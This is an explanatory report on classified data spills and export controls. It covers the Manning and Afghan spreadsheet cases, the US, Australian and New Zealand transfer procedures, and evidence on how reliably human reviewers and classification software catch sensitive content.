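Chelsea Manning was a junior US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with authorised access to a network classified Secret. The army's charge sheet lists databases with more than 380,000 records from the war in Iraq, 90,000 from Afghanistan, 250,000 from the State Department and 700 from the military command responsible for Guantánamo Bay.

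Manning wrote a program to download files automatically, as the National Cyber Security Centre describes in a case study. People at the base could download music and games on their work computers and burn them to CD, so burning a disc would not have looked strange. Manning moved the files by CD to a personal laptop and then to a memory card, and took the card to the United States hidden in a camera. The files went to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, in early 2010.

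The army learned who was responsible because Manning described the copying in online messages in May 2010 to Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who told the authorities. The army arrested Manning later that month. In 2013 a court-martial convicted Manning of espionage and theft offences, but not of aiding the enemy, and sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison. President Obama later commuted most of the sentence.

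The charge sheet values each stolen set of records only at more than $1,000, the threshold for the theft offence, and gives no total cost. At the sentencing hearing, Brigadier General Robert Carr, who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage, could not name anyone whose identification in the files had led an enemy to kill them.

None of the precautions against spillage would have helped, because Manning knew what the files held and that taking them was forbidden. Blocking the disc burners would have closed this route, and the Pentagon ordered restrictions on removable media afterwards. An alarm on bulk downloads might also have worked, because hardly any analysts need to download a quarter of a million diplomatic cables.

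### The Afghan spreadsheet

The UK's largest recent case was an accident in which someone at the MoD emailed a file from an official system to a person outside government. The file did not pass through a cross-domain device, but the case still shows how an export fails when the sender cannot see all of the data.

After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, many Afghans who had worked with British forces applied to move to the UK. On 22 February 2022 a defence official emailed a spreadsheet of applicants to a trusted contact, believing there was a legitimate operational reason to do so. The file appeared to cover around 150 applicants, according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) reports that it actually held 33,345 lines of data on about 18,700 applicants, with names, contact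 details and, in some cases, family information.

Accounts differ on where the rest of the data was. Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* describes hidden rows, while the BBC's *Government unable to calculate Afghan data breach cost, watchdog says* describes a hidden tab. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, says only that the data was not evident to the sender.

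The MoD learned of the leak 18 months later, on 14 August 2023, after someone posted details of ten people from the file on Facebook. Two journalists also contacted it. The MoD had the posts removed and went to the High Court, which on 1 September granted a *super-injunction*, an order that banned disclosure of both the leak and the order itself. The court accepted the MoD's assessment that the Taliban would be highly likely to obtain the data if the leak were publicized. The government then set up a secret scheme to bring the people at highest risk to Britain. The public learned of all this only on 15 July 2025, when the court lifted the order.

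The MoD put the cost of the secret scheme at about £850 million, of which the government had spent around £400 million by July 2025. It had also run up at least £2.5 million in legal costs and did not know how much compensation it might owe. The auditors could not confirm the £850 million because the MoD did not give them enough evidence for it and had not recorded the scheme's spending separately. The MoD said it had to avoid separate records to comply with the super-injunction.

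The real cost of resettlement may well be lower. The MoD first expected 7,355 people to come because of the leak, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Afghan resettlement schemes* (2026) gives a revised figure of 4,926, mainly because many of the others turned out to qualify under an existing scheme. At the MoD's estimate of £128,000 a person, that comes to about £630 million. That estimate is probably too high, because the MoD included spending from 2023-24 onwards but divided it only among people due to arrive from 2025-26. The investigation's total of £5.7 billion covers all Afghan resettlement from 2021 to 2033, most of which would have happened without the leak.

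In July 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee called the breach "not simply an individual mistake, but a foreseeable systemic failure", as quoted in EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*. The committee blamed unsuitable tools, weak procedures and poor training, and said that policy choices made in secret had also affected the cost. The MoD counted 49 separate breaches between 2021 and 2025 in the unit that handled the applications, which supports the charge of systemic failure.

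The spreadsheet had all the problems the Cabinet Office officials had identified: it kept data outside a proper database, had hidden contents and was sent by email. Yet it is not among the incidents they studied in September 2023, when the super-injunction was already in force.

### After a spill

Suppose the aid agency has received the report containing a Secret paragraph. The ministry's security staff first *isolate* the message by stopping the mail servers from passing it on and disconnecting the machines that hold it. They ask the analyst and the recipient not to delete it, because deletion can destroy evidence of where the message went and still leave its contents on the disc.

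Next they *trace copies*, which may be in the analyst's sent folder, on mail servers at both ends, in overnight backups, on the recipient's phone, or with anyone the recipient forwarded the message to. Then they *sanitise* each device, which means making the data unrecoverable. Overwriting a whole magnetic disc normally achieves this. A flash drive may write new data next to the old instead of over it, so staff use the drive's own erase command or destroy the drive.

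They also *report* the spill as soon as they discover it, using a channel that can carry Secret information, because describing the leaked information in an ordinary email could expose it again. The owner of the information needs the report to judge the damage, warn anyone in danger and change whatever can still be changed. For American contractors, the Defense Security Service makes the government official who owns the information responsible for setting any special requirements for contaminated systems.

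This is manageable if every copy is on machines that the ministry controls or that belong to people willing to help. Even then, a clean-up can spread the data. In 2017 the UK's inquiry into child sexual abuse sent an email that exposed victims' email addresses to one another. It then sent messages asking them to delete the email, and some recipients replied to everyone. With the Afghan spreadsheet, the MoD tried to warn applicants in Pakistan within days, but held back from contacting others partly because the warnings might have spread the information.

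### Can either kind of harm be undone?

Once a secret is disclosed, the ministry cannot make the people who have it forget it, or prove that they have destroyed every copy. The Cabinet Office took down its file of home addresses after two hours and 21 minutes, but by then it had been accessed 3,872 times. If the ministry's patch turns out to be malicious, by contrast, the administrators can disconnect the network, wipe the machines and reinstall everything from copies older than the patch. This may be slow, as the Pentagon's clean-up of agent.btz was, but every infected machine belongs to the ministry, which can replace it if necessary.

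Some implants survive a rebuild. In 2018 ESET, a Slovak security company, described LoJax, which hid in the chip that holds a computer's start-up code. Wiping or replacing the hard disc did not remove it, because the code on the chip ran first and reinfected Windows. Administrators could still remove it by rewriting the chip or replacing the motherboard, but they would have to know it was there. A ministry that rebuilds its machines without checking the chips may wrongly believe that it has recovered.

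Rebuilding also doesn't undo harm done before anyone noticed. It would not have repaired a centrifuge at Natanz. If a program like fast16 had been altering an engineering firm's calculations for a year, the firm would have to work out which results were wrong and what it had already built from them. An import can therefore do permanent harm too, especially when it corrupts something people rely on outside the network.

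But some disclosures stop mattering. Unit 5's sailing date is of little use to an enemy once the unit has landed, and a stolen password is useless once its owner has changed it. The claim that disclosure is irreversible is strongest for secrets that last for decades and cannot be changed, such as the design of a weapon or the name of someone who helped a foreign army.

The Afghan data seemed to belong in this lasting group, but Paul Rimmer, who reviewed the government's response, concluded in June 2025 that it had lost value to the Taliban. He found that being in the file was unlikely by itself to make someone a target, and that the data might not have spread as widely as officials had feared. The danger fell even though nobody had recalled the spreadsheet. Ministers did not have these findings in 2023, when they had to decide whom to move. The government had spent hundreds of millions of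 pounds before it learned that the risk was probably smaller than it had thought.

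## Who may release data from the more sensitive network, and what must be checked first?

A ministry can rarely recover a secret once it has left the network, so export rules require most of the work to be done before the transfer. Someone has to read everything in the file and approve its release, and someone has to check that nothing else leaves with it.

### Who does what

Suppose an engineer at an American defence contractor has made twelve slides about the cooling fans in a new radar. The fans' manufacturer needs the slides, but they are on the contractor's Secret network, which it cannot use. Getting them out involves a subject expert, a release authority and a data transfer agent.

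The *subject expert* judges the content. The Defense Security Service requires this person to know the program and how the government classifies information about it, and makes them responsible for ensuring that the file contains nothing it shouldn't. The expert works from a *security classification guide*, the government's list of what is classified about a program. For this radar, the size of the fans might be unclassified and the transmitter's power Secret. A reviewer who did not know the radar could easily overlook the power figure.

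The *release authority* approves the export. The American manual requires the log to name whoever approved each transfer. In Australia the approver must be a "trustworthy source", such as the chief information security officer or a delegate. New Zealand's "trusted sources" come from a strictly limited list. Each agency bases its list on its business needs and a risk assessment, and the authority that accredits the system must approve it.

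The *data transfer agent* copies the file and runs the technical checks. An employee becomes an agent when a manager requests the appointment, the employee signs to accept responsibility, and a security officer certifies that the employee understands the risks. The manager also promises that staff will move data out of the classified system "only when absolutely necessary". Companies must keep the number of agents to a minimum. The Defense Security Service's *RMF FAQ* (2018) counts agents as privileged users, even if they only bring data in.

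An *authorizing official*, rather than any of these people, approves the procedure in advance, including the permitted file types and the transfer method. This official accepts, on the government's behalf, the risk of running the system and does not need to see the slides.

The Defense Security Service's older guidance, *Trusted Download*, made the jobs less distinct by letting one "knowledgeable user" both review a file and copy it. Separating them makes sense because they require different knowledge. The radar expert may not know that a chart can contain a whole spreadsheet, and the agent, who does know, may not recognise the Secret number in it. But the separation is incomplete, because the agent's appointment form also requires extensive knowledge of the classification guides.

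### Human review and the second person

Reliable human review appears in the main American catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-4(9), "Human Reviews", requires an organisation to enforce such reviews for certain flows of information under certain conditions, but lets the organisation specify both. An organisation could therefore adopt the control and apply it to almost nothing. In its commentary, NIST expects automated filters to make the decisions wherever they can, with people reviewing the rest or adding a second check. The manual is stricter about contractors' exports and requires a comprehensive review of the data in every high-to-low transfer.

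The standard for a comprehensive review has depended on the medium. For large printed documents, *Trusted Download* allowed a reviewer to read as little as 20% of the pages. If a 1,000-page document has one page containing a secret and the reviewer reads 200 pages at random, the reviewer will miss that page four times in five. With three such pages, the reviewer will still miss all of them about half the time. For electronic files, both the older guidance and the 2019 manual require staff to review everything, not just a random sample.

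*Two-person integrity*, as DCSA explains it, requires two authorised people to be physically present throughout a sensitive action. *Dual authorization* requires two people to each approve an action or perform a separate part of it. For example, only the agent may copy data to a disc, and only the security manager may switch on the computer's ability to write to one. If the manager switches it on and leaves, the agent could copy an extra folder with no one watching. Under two-person integrity, a colleague would still be there. Neither rule stops two people who have agreed to steal something together.

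Dual authorization works only if the computer cannot normally write to a disc. In 2010, after Manning's disclosures, US Cyber Command, which defends the American military's networks, issued order 10-133. It disables writing to removable media by default on machines connected to SIPRNet, the US Secret-level network, so someone has to grant an exception before anyone can burn a disc. The machines can still read discs, so the order restricts exports but still lets administrators bring in a patch.

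### Getting a slide deck out

The American procedure for high-to-low transfers is called *assured file transfer* (formerly *trusted download*). For the radar slides, the steps are as follows, and two people are present throughout.

The transfer needs a documented mission justification, which here is that the fan maker cannot build the fans without the slides. The agent uses a factory-fresh disc, so that it holds no older data, and scans it for malware. Even on a new disc, a few old operating systems, such as Windows 95, could fill the unused space at the end of a file with random bytes from the computer's memory, some of them perhaps classified, so *Trusted Download* required a special copying tool on those systems.

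The next check is the file format. The manual authorises only five: plain text, web pages (HTML) and three kinds of image (JPEG, BMP and GIF). PowerPoint is not among them, so the company will have to release the slides as images. To send anything else, the company must describe the format or method in the system's security plan and get the authorizing official's approval after a rigorous review. Under the older guidance, the government customer who owned the data had to accept the extra risk in writing.

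Staff normally convert a file first and review the result, but slides are an exception. Saving a slide as an image merges its layers, after which nobody can select an object and delete it. Merging would destroy a word that lay completely under a picture, but faint or tiny writing would survive in the image. The reviewers therefore open the slides in PowerPoint and

- read the headers and footers, including those on the notes and handouts;
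- check the master designs, which put the same text or logo on every slide;
- break up every group of objects on each slide until nothing is left to ungroup;
- step through the objects one at a time with the tab key, and move, recolour or delete any that PowerPoint outlines but that they cannot see;
- open the data behind each chart.

The last step matters here because the engineer pasted in a chart of fan speeds, which also copied in the spreadsheet behind it. The spreadsheet's third column gives the transmitter's power. The expert recognises the figures and deletes them.

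Word documents need a similar search through comments, footnotes, tracked changes and hidden text. Old versions of Word also had a "fast save" option that could leave deleted text in the file, so the reviewers finish by saving a fresh copy.

The reviewers now save the slides as twelve JPEG images, which have no notes, layers or spreadsheets, and look at every one. GIF images need more care because one file can hold several frames and some viewers show only the first. The 2019 manual recommends viewing GIFs in Internet Explorer or Netscape, although Netscape's owner stopped supporting it in 2008.

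They also check the file and folder names, since a name can itself be classified, and consider whether the twelve images together reveal more than each does alone. This aggregation check covers only what is on the disc, so it would not have caught the ministry's leaflet, notice and catering tender, which went out separately.

The agent puts the images in an empty folder, so that no stray file goes with them, copies them to the disc and write-protects it. The agent then lists the disc's contents and runs a command to compare each copy with its original. If anything unintended turns up, the disc counts as classified, and the procedure for Unix systems forbids using it for such a transfer again. Otherwise the agent labels it Unclassified and completes the log entry. The entry records the date, the files and their format, the two systems, the number of copies, and the names of the agent and of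 the people who requested and approved the transfer.

A simpler method is to print the document and have a knowledgeable person read it, which *Trusted Download* calls the only "SAFE" way to remove unclassified information from a classified system. Someone can then scan the pages into a computer on the low side. The printout leaves out hidden worksheets and earlier drafts stored in the file. The 2019 manual does not count printing as an assured file transfer, and requires only the review and the usual markings. But printing does not remove a Secret paragraph from the visible text, and it is impractical for a database of a million rows.

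### Why programs may not leave

The procedure bars the export of executable programs. Such a program is stored as a long series of numbers for a processor to run, which people cannot read. According to the Defense Security Service, staff generally cannot determine the classification of a file that is neither text nor graphics "without intensive technical analysis". They must therefore assume it is classified. The rule also covers compressed archives and binary databases, and the 2019 manual repeats it almost word for word.

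The rule follows from running the network system high, which means treating every file as Secret until a reviewer clears it. Reviewers cannot clear a file they cannot read, so unreadable files stay on the network. Most of these files may well contain nothing secret, but nobody has to show that a file is sensitive to keep it there.

Staff work around the rule by sending something that people can read. They unpack an archive, export a database as plain text, or send a program's *source code* (the text its programmers wrote) and then compile it into a runnable program on the low side.

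This fails when the source code is classified but the compiled program is not, which some classification guides allow. Under the manual, staff then inspect the program with a *hex editor*, software that displays a file byte by byte, to check that nothing classified survived compilation. A secret project name in an error message would show up as ordinary letters, but a number probably would not be recognizable. Suppose the program contains the radar's operating frequency, 9.4 gigahertz, which is Secret. An ordinary PC stores 9.4 as the four bytes 66 66 16 41, which a hex editor typically shows as "ff.A", among thousands of similar lines.

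New Zealand bans importing executables for a different reason, which is what they might do when they run. Testing can reveal some of that behaviour, but running a program may reveal nothing about the information it contains.

### Which American rules are current

The 2019 manual was version 2.0. Version 2.1, DCSA's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020), followed in March 2020, and Neto's *Best Practices for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System* based its advice to contractors on version 2.2. The agency has since replaced the manual with the DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* page. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe the guide as "newly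 published" in March 2026.

DCSA distributes the guide through its authorisation system for contractors and on request, not on its public website. The steps for slides and programs changed little between *Trusted Download* and the 2019 manual, which even kept the advice about Netscape, so they have probably changed little since. The 2019 manual required two-person integrity for transfers between systems of the same classification as well as for high-to-low transfers, but DCSA's later public answers to contractors' questions described it as a requirement for high-to-low transfers only. The owner of the information may still ask for more.

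At the March meeting, a contractors' representative argued that the agency's regional offices should apply the new document as a guide, not as a new set of requirements. The representative also asked for help with software licences and firmware updates that must be validated over the internet, which a classified network cannot connect to. Staff may then have to carry some data out of the network before they can use what they have brought in.

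### Australia: the signed release

In the American procedure, two people watch the agent copy the data to ensure that the disc holds what the reviewers approved. The Australian Signals Directorate's rules of June 2026 get a similar assurance from a digital signature. They require a trustworthy source to review, authorise and sign any data that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system.

The approver's computer signs a file by calculating a short value from the file's exact contents and a secret key that only the approver holds. Staff who export the file by hand must check the signature first. The check fails if someone has changed or swapped the file since the approval. But as with the SolarWinds update, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. If the approver overlooks the transmitter's power, the signed file will still contain it.

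Staff must also check every manual export for protective markings that don't suit the destination, and search all text from Secret and Top Secret systems for keywords such as the names of secret projects. The keyword search would not have worked on the radar slides once they were JPEGs, because a JPEG stores words as pixels, not text. To both convert the slides and search them, an organisation would have to run the search first or use software that recognises text in images.

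Some markings restrict access by nationality. A document marked for Australian eyes only must not reach a foreign system, even one with the same classification. Agencies therefore need procedures to stop such exports, and New Zealand requires a special filter for its equivalent marking.

The September update to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) keeps all these export duties but changes two phrases. The June rules limited trustworthy sources to "people and services" that the chief information security officer had verified and authorised, and the update changes this to "people and systems". So neither version requires the approver to be human, and an agency could in principle let an automated filter authorise and sign an export. The update also holds "human users", rather than just "users", accountable for the transfers they perform.

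### New Zealand: less checking for rigid formats

Some exports happen too often for a person to read each one. A navy might send its ships' positions from a Secret system to a less sensitive one every minute. GCSB allows lighter checks for such *highly formatted textual data* because it is less likely to contain anything hidden.

Suppose each message consists of a ship's number, a latitude, a longitude and a time. A filter can check that the latitude is a number (a *data type* check) and that it lies between −90 and 90 (a *data range* check), and a paragraph of Secret text would fail both. Agencies must also check protective markings, use a filter designed for the purpose and audit at least part of the logs every month. GCSB claims only that the format partly reduces the risk. A valid position can still be secret, for example if the ship is not supposed to be there.

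For less structured text, such as a report, GCSB adds further automated checks. If the filter cannot determine the data's classification, GCSB recommends that a human trusted source assess it. Agencies should audit the complete transfer logs every month. Those that do not must audit random parts of the logs every week, at unpredictable times.

The same chapter requires a trusted source to approve all data going to a less sensitive system, but doesn't explain how this applies to a stream of automatic messages. The sensible reading is that the trusted source approves the type of message once, since approving each position separately would defeat the purpose of the filter.

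New Zealand also requires a trusted source to sign exported data if the data will cross a network that untrusted people or systems can reach. On Secret and Confidential systems, the gateway must verify the authority to release the data before letting it out.

### The two sets of duties compared

| Duty | Import | Export |
|---|---|---|
| People (US) | one data transfer agent | a data transfer agent, with a second authorised person present |
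| Justification (US) | none required | a documented mission need |
| Approval (Australia, Secret and above) | only for data that fails a check | for all data, before it leaves |
| Main content check | malicious and active content | classified or wrongly marked content |
| File types (US) | no set list | five, with others by exception |
| Disc or drive (US) | a test that the high side cannot write to it | new from the factory, write-protected after copying |
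| Signature | the supplier's (New Zealand) | the release authority's (Australia, and New Zealand in some cases) |
| Data that fails a check (Australia) | quarantine until someone reviews it | the same |
| Log (all three) | every transfer | every transfer |
| Log checks (Australia, Secret and above) | all entries, at least monthly | the same |

The last three rows are the same in both directions because they concern the person making the transfer more than the data. Australia and New Zealand hold users accountable for what they move in either direction, and the United States requires a trained, appointed agent for both. This is partly because the same person can smuggle malicious code in and steal data. The Australian Signals Directorate wants staff to check the logs for signs of both, and recommends recording who authorised each transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how.

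The content checks also overlap more than the table suggests, since a file that leaves a Secret network is an import for whoever receives it. The American export procedure includes a malware scan, and one of its stated aims is to prevent the introduction of malicious software.

### What the extra steps buy, and what they cost

For the radar slides, the extra steps kept the fan maker from learning the transmitter's power. Nobody knows how many real disclosures such steps prevent, but failures are easier to count. DCSA documented 815 security violations by contractors in fiscal year 2025, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 58.9% of them, or about 480, were data spills. The program had about 4,550 active classified systems in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, so there was roughly one spill for every nine or ten systems.

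These figures show that spills are common even where a strict export procedure exists, but not that the procedure fails, since some of the spills may have come from people who skipped it or from mistakes unrelated to a planned transfer. The figures also leave out spills that nobody noticed. A spill can be expensive because the government owner of the data may order the contractor to destroy a contaminated drive instead of cleaning it.

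The Defense Security Service concedes that manual transfers are "time consuming, labor intensive". Its manual gives no times, so the following is a rough estimate. If each of the twelve slides has 30 objects and a reviewer spends five seconds on each object, that step takes half an hour. If everything else takes another half hour, the transfer lasts an hour and, with two people present, uses two hours of work. Exporting ten such decks a week would take the equivalent of half a full-time job. An import of the same size needs one agent, two scans and a write-protect test.

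The rules also slow the work. Having few agents limits how many people can take data out, but the engineer may have to wait until an agent and a second authorised person are both free. The fan maker gets pictures, so its engineers will have to retype any figures they want to use.

The American military has looked for faster methods. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, describes burning CDs by hand to move data between unclassified and classified networks as "cumbersome", and reports that the Pentagon's information systems agency has approval to use a cross-domain solution instead. The 2019 manual for contractors recommends an automated review tool over a manual checklist. Such a tool could find the spreadsheet behind the chart in seconds, but it could not identify the third column as Secret unless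 someone who understood the radar had specified what to look for.

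## How reliable is human review of outgoing data?

An export procedure can require two people to open every object on a slide, but it cannot ensure that either of them will recognise the transmitter's power when they see it. "Reliable" in *reliable human review* refers to the requirement that a person approve each transfer, not to how often that person is right.

A reviewer has to do four things, and failing at any one of them can let a secret out. The reviewer has to see everything in the file, which the official who sent the Afghan spreadsheet did not. The reviewer also has to know what is secret and stay attentive through hundreds of harmless files before the one that matters. Finally, the reviewer has to judge meaning, because "9.4" may be a radar's frequency in one sentence and the price of a fan in the next.

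### The missing error rate

No government appears to publish the share of secrets that its release reviewers miss. Calculating it would require knowing how many secrets the reviewers handled, including those that nobody has noticed since. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from people doing similar work.

The closest thing to a public count of what reviewers miss concerns American nuclear secrets. In 1999 the US Department of Energy began rereading files that other agencies had already declassified and opened to the public at the National Archives. The results of three rounds of this rereading come from its *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007), another report in the same series, and Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006).

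| Released pages reread | Pages with nuclear secrets | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |
| about 28 million | 60 | 1 in 470,000 |

These are not miss rates, which would also depend on how many secret pages the original reviewers held back. In the middle row, they missed half of the secret pages they saw if they had held back another 1,193, but only 1% if they had held back 118,000. The rates also vary several hundredfold, probably because some collections had far more nuclear material to begin with.

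In the 2007 report, 307 of the 515 documents containing the 1,193 pages had wrong markings, which may have misled the reviewers who released them. The documents had been released by the State Department and the National Archives, not the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy said that training for other agencies' reviewers had lowered the error rate.

American auditors graded 16 declassification programmes in fiscal year 2012. According to the National Archives, all passed and all but one scored at least 90%. But programmes earn these grades partly by not withholding or referring records unnecessarily, so a 90% score doesn't mean reviewers caught 90% of the secrets.

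### A test with an answer key

McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis's 2020 study, *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, used real British government documents that government experts had already judged, so the number of sensitive documents was known. Eight people with a background in politics or international relations received an hour's training, then looked for documents with sensitive personal information or material that could harm foreign relations. Each person read 20 documents without help, of which five were sensitive.

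Together, the reviewers caught 13 of a possible 40, or 32.5%, and one reviewer caught none. They also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless documents. Averaged over the two kinds of document, their accuracy was no better than chance.

These reviewers were beginners, and each saw only five sensitive documents. Harm to foreign relations is also a vaguer idea than a radar's transmitter power, where a reviewer can check whether a classification guide lists it. But experts find the task hard too. When four of them judged the same 50 documents in an earlier study, their agreement scored 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Many departments nevertheless have a single expert review each document and treat the result as correct.

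### When secrets are rare

A quarter of the documents in that test were sensitive, but a reviewer of routine exports may go weeks without seeing a sensitive document. Psychologists have found that people get worse at spotting things that rarely appear.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experimenters found the same *low prevalence effect* with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

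In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff disputed the first explanation, arguing that many misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect almost disappeared. Wolfe's group replied that people still failed to notice many rare targets in harder, baggage-like pictures. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

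People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried remedies including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one remedy helped people catch more rare targets, which was to give them short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms. An export office could copy this by slipping dummy secrets into the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

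How far this applies to documents is uncertain. A reviewer who must step through every object on a slide can't give up early, whereas a volunteer glancing at a picture can. But real secrets are probably rarer than one file in a hundred, and export reviewers seldom learn that they missed something. The effect very likely runs in the same direction for documents, but the 30% figure may not carry over.

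Reviewers miss more when they read only part of a document. A reviewer who reads a random 20% of a printout has an 80% chance of missing a lone sensitive page. If they also overlook 30% of the secrets on the pages they read, they will catch it only 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of the time. To have a 95% chance of reading that page, they would have to read 95% of the document. Sampling works better when a document contains many secrets. With ten sensitive pages, a 20% sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one, and spotting one is enough to stop the release.

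### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of secrets. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same secret 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they miss 30% together, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, together they miss

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

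Lawyers have produced some evidence on what *r* might be. When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the US Justice Department demanded all documents relevant to the deal. A team of 225 lawyers read 1.6 million items in four months, at a cost of $13.6 million. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot gave a random sample of 5,000 of these documents to two new teams of experienced reviewers, who did not know the first team's decisions.

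The new teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents, but they would have agreed on about 61% by chance because both rejected most documents. The first lawyers had marked 488 of the documents as relevant, of which one new team found 238 and the other 263. If the teams' mistakes had been independent, the documents missed by both would have made up 24% of the 488. They made up 28%, so the correlation between the teams' misses, *r*, is about 0.2. With that correlation, if two reviewers each miss 30% of the items they should catch, about 13% would get past both.

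So a second reader can help a good deal, at least when the two work separately. The true overlap in what the two teams missed may have been even smaller, since some of those documents may not have been relevant. But the lawyers were looking for relevant documents, not secrets, and two radar reviewers who rely on the same classification guide will both miss whatever it leaves out. The American two-person rule for exports doesn't require separate readings, so it does more to prevent theft than to catch mistakes.

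How disagreements between readers are settled also matters. In the Verizon study, a senior lawyer settled the 1,487 disagreements, and the combined review then contained only 216 of the 488 documents, fewer than either team had found alone. The senior lawyer (Oot, one of the study's authors) may well have been right about relevance. But an export office that lets a third person overrule an objection can lose the entire benefit of a second reader.

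Letting either reader stop the file is safer, but it also blocks more harmless documents. If each reader wrongly flags a third of harmless documents, as the beginners in the British test did, two independent readers will together block more than half of them.

### Reviewing at speed

In January 2026 the US Justice Department published millions of pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after staff had reviewed them to black out victims' names. The files were not classified, but the reviewers' work was much like that of an export office. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026) reports that staff in one division had to review 1,000 pages a day. That allows about 29 seconds a page in an eight-hour day, and more than two-thirds of the 232 people assigned missed the target.

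The reviewers were inconsistent. One item appeared six times with different parts blacked out each time, according to OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026). They also missed details that could be combined across documents, such as victims' first names in one and last names in another (Michigan Public, 2026). They didn't know everything that was sensitive, either. After the release, victims and their lawyers supplied nicknames and email addresses that the department then had to search for (WUFT, 2026).

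The deputy attorney general put the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials", as quoted by PBS. That would be 30 of three million pages. The Wall Street Journal found the names of at least 43 victims, in a count republished by To Vima. Even if the official figure was right, an error rate that looks negligible per page can still expose dozens of people.

### The State Department's trial

The State Department has a similar volume problem with its *cables*, the formal messages between Washington and its embassies. It must review classified cables after 25 years, and it expects the number due for review to grow from just over 100,000 a year to more than 650,000 by 2030. In October 2022 it began testing whether software could do part of the review.

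The head of the review programme described the trial for the American Historical Association (2023). Data scientists trained the software on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997. Its decisions to declassify were correct 99.29% of the time, but its decisions to keep a cable secret were correct only 81.43% of the time because the designers had made it cautious. The department then retrained it and ran it on the 121,536 cables from 1998. In 20 minutes it cleared 72,891, held back 1,427 and left 47,218 for people to decide.

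Officials described the software as 97% as accurate as humans, according to Federal News Network. But most cables are harmless, so the software could have high overall accuracy and still clear many of the sensitive ones. If the test rates held for 1998, about 520 of the cables it cleared should have stayed secret, and about 1,160 of those it held back were sensitive. It would therefore have cleared about three in ten of the sensitive cables on which it made a decision.

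This is a rough estimate, and the whole system probably did much better, because most of the sensitive cables were presumably among the 47,218 that went to people, and people also checked the software's decisions. But "correct" here means only that the software's decisions matched those of earlier human reviewers, so the test could not reveal a mistake that both had made.

By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). That reduction is worth the risk of mistakes when the secrets are 25 years old, but each mistake could do more harm when a ministry releases a report it has just written.

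### What newer software can judge

Software that detects sensitive documents can look more accurate in tests than it is if the test documents still contain their classification markings. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained a simple program on word frequencies in American cables. It separated sensitive cables from others with 99% accuracy when the text still contained phrases such as "this cable is classified SECRET", but with 86% accuracy on a set of 16,000 cables without such phrases. Their best model still missed 13% of the sensitive cables. The lower accuracy matters more for an export filter, because the dangerous file is often one that somebody forgot to mark.

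Language models can also judge text without special training. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) gave two models 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House records and asked which were internal advice that the government may withhold. A small model that can run on an isolated network caught 80% of the protected sentences at best, and just over half of the sentences it flagged were protected. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model, did about the same. These results probably understate what language models can do, because far stronger models exist and both models saw each sentence without the surrounding document.

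Larooij and Graus also added a second copy of the small model to criticise the first, and a third to settle disagreements. Their best version then caught 46% of protected sentences, down from 80%, because the extra copies led it to drop correct flags. Adding an arbiter had also made the Verizon lawyers' review miss more.

### Dividing the work

Software is better than human reviewers at some parts of this work. It can open the spreadsheet behind every chart, compare a file with thousands of earlier releases, and check the last file of the day as carefully as the first. It would not black out a name in one copy of an email and leave it in an identical copy.

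People are better able than programs to notice that something new has become sensitive. A program trained on last year's decisions has no examples of a project that began this week, but an analyst working on the project knows that its name is secret. The State Department keeps people in the process partly to catch changes in topic. A person can also be held accountable for a release and explain it to the data's owner.

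Pairing a reviewer with a program doesn't always combine these strengths. McDonald and colleagues also gave their eight reviewers predictions from a simulated classifier that caught 60% of the sensitive documents. The reviewers' own catch rate rose from 32.5% to 57.5% and they read 72% faster, but they did no better than the classifier alone. With predictions that were always right, they caught 85%, which means they overruled some correct warnings. An export office would do better to let reviewers flag documents freely but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a warning from the software.

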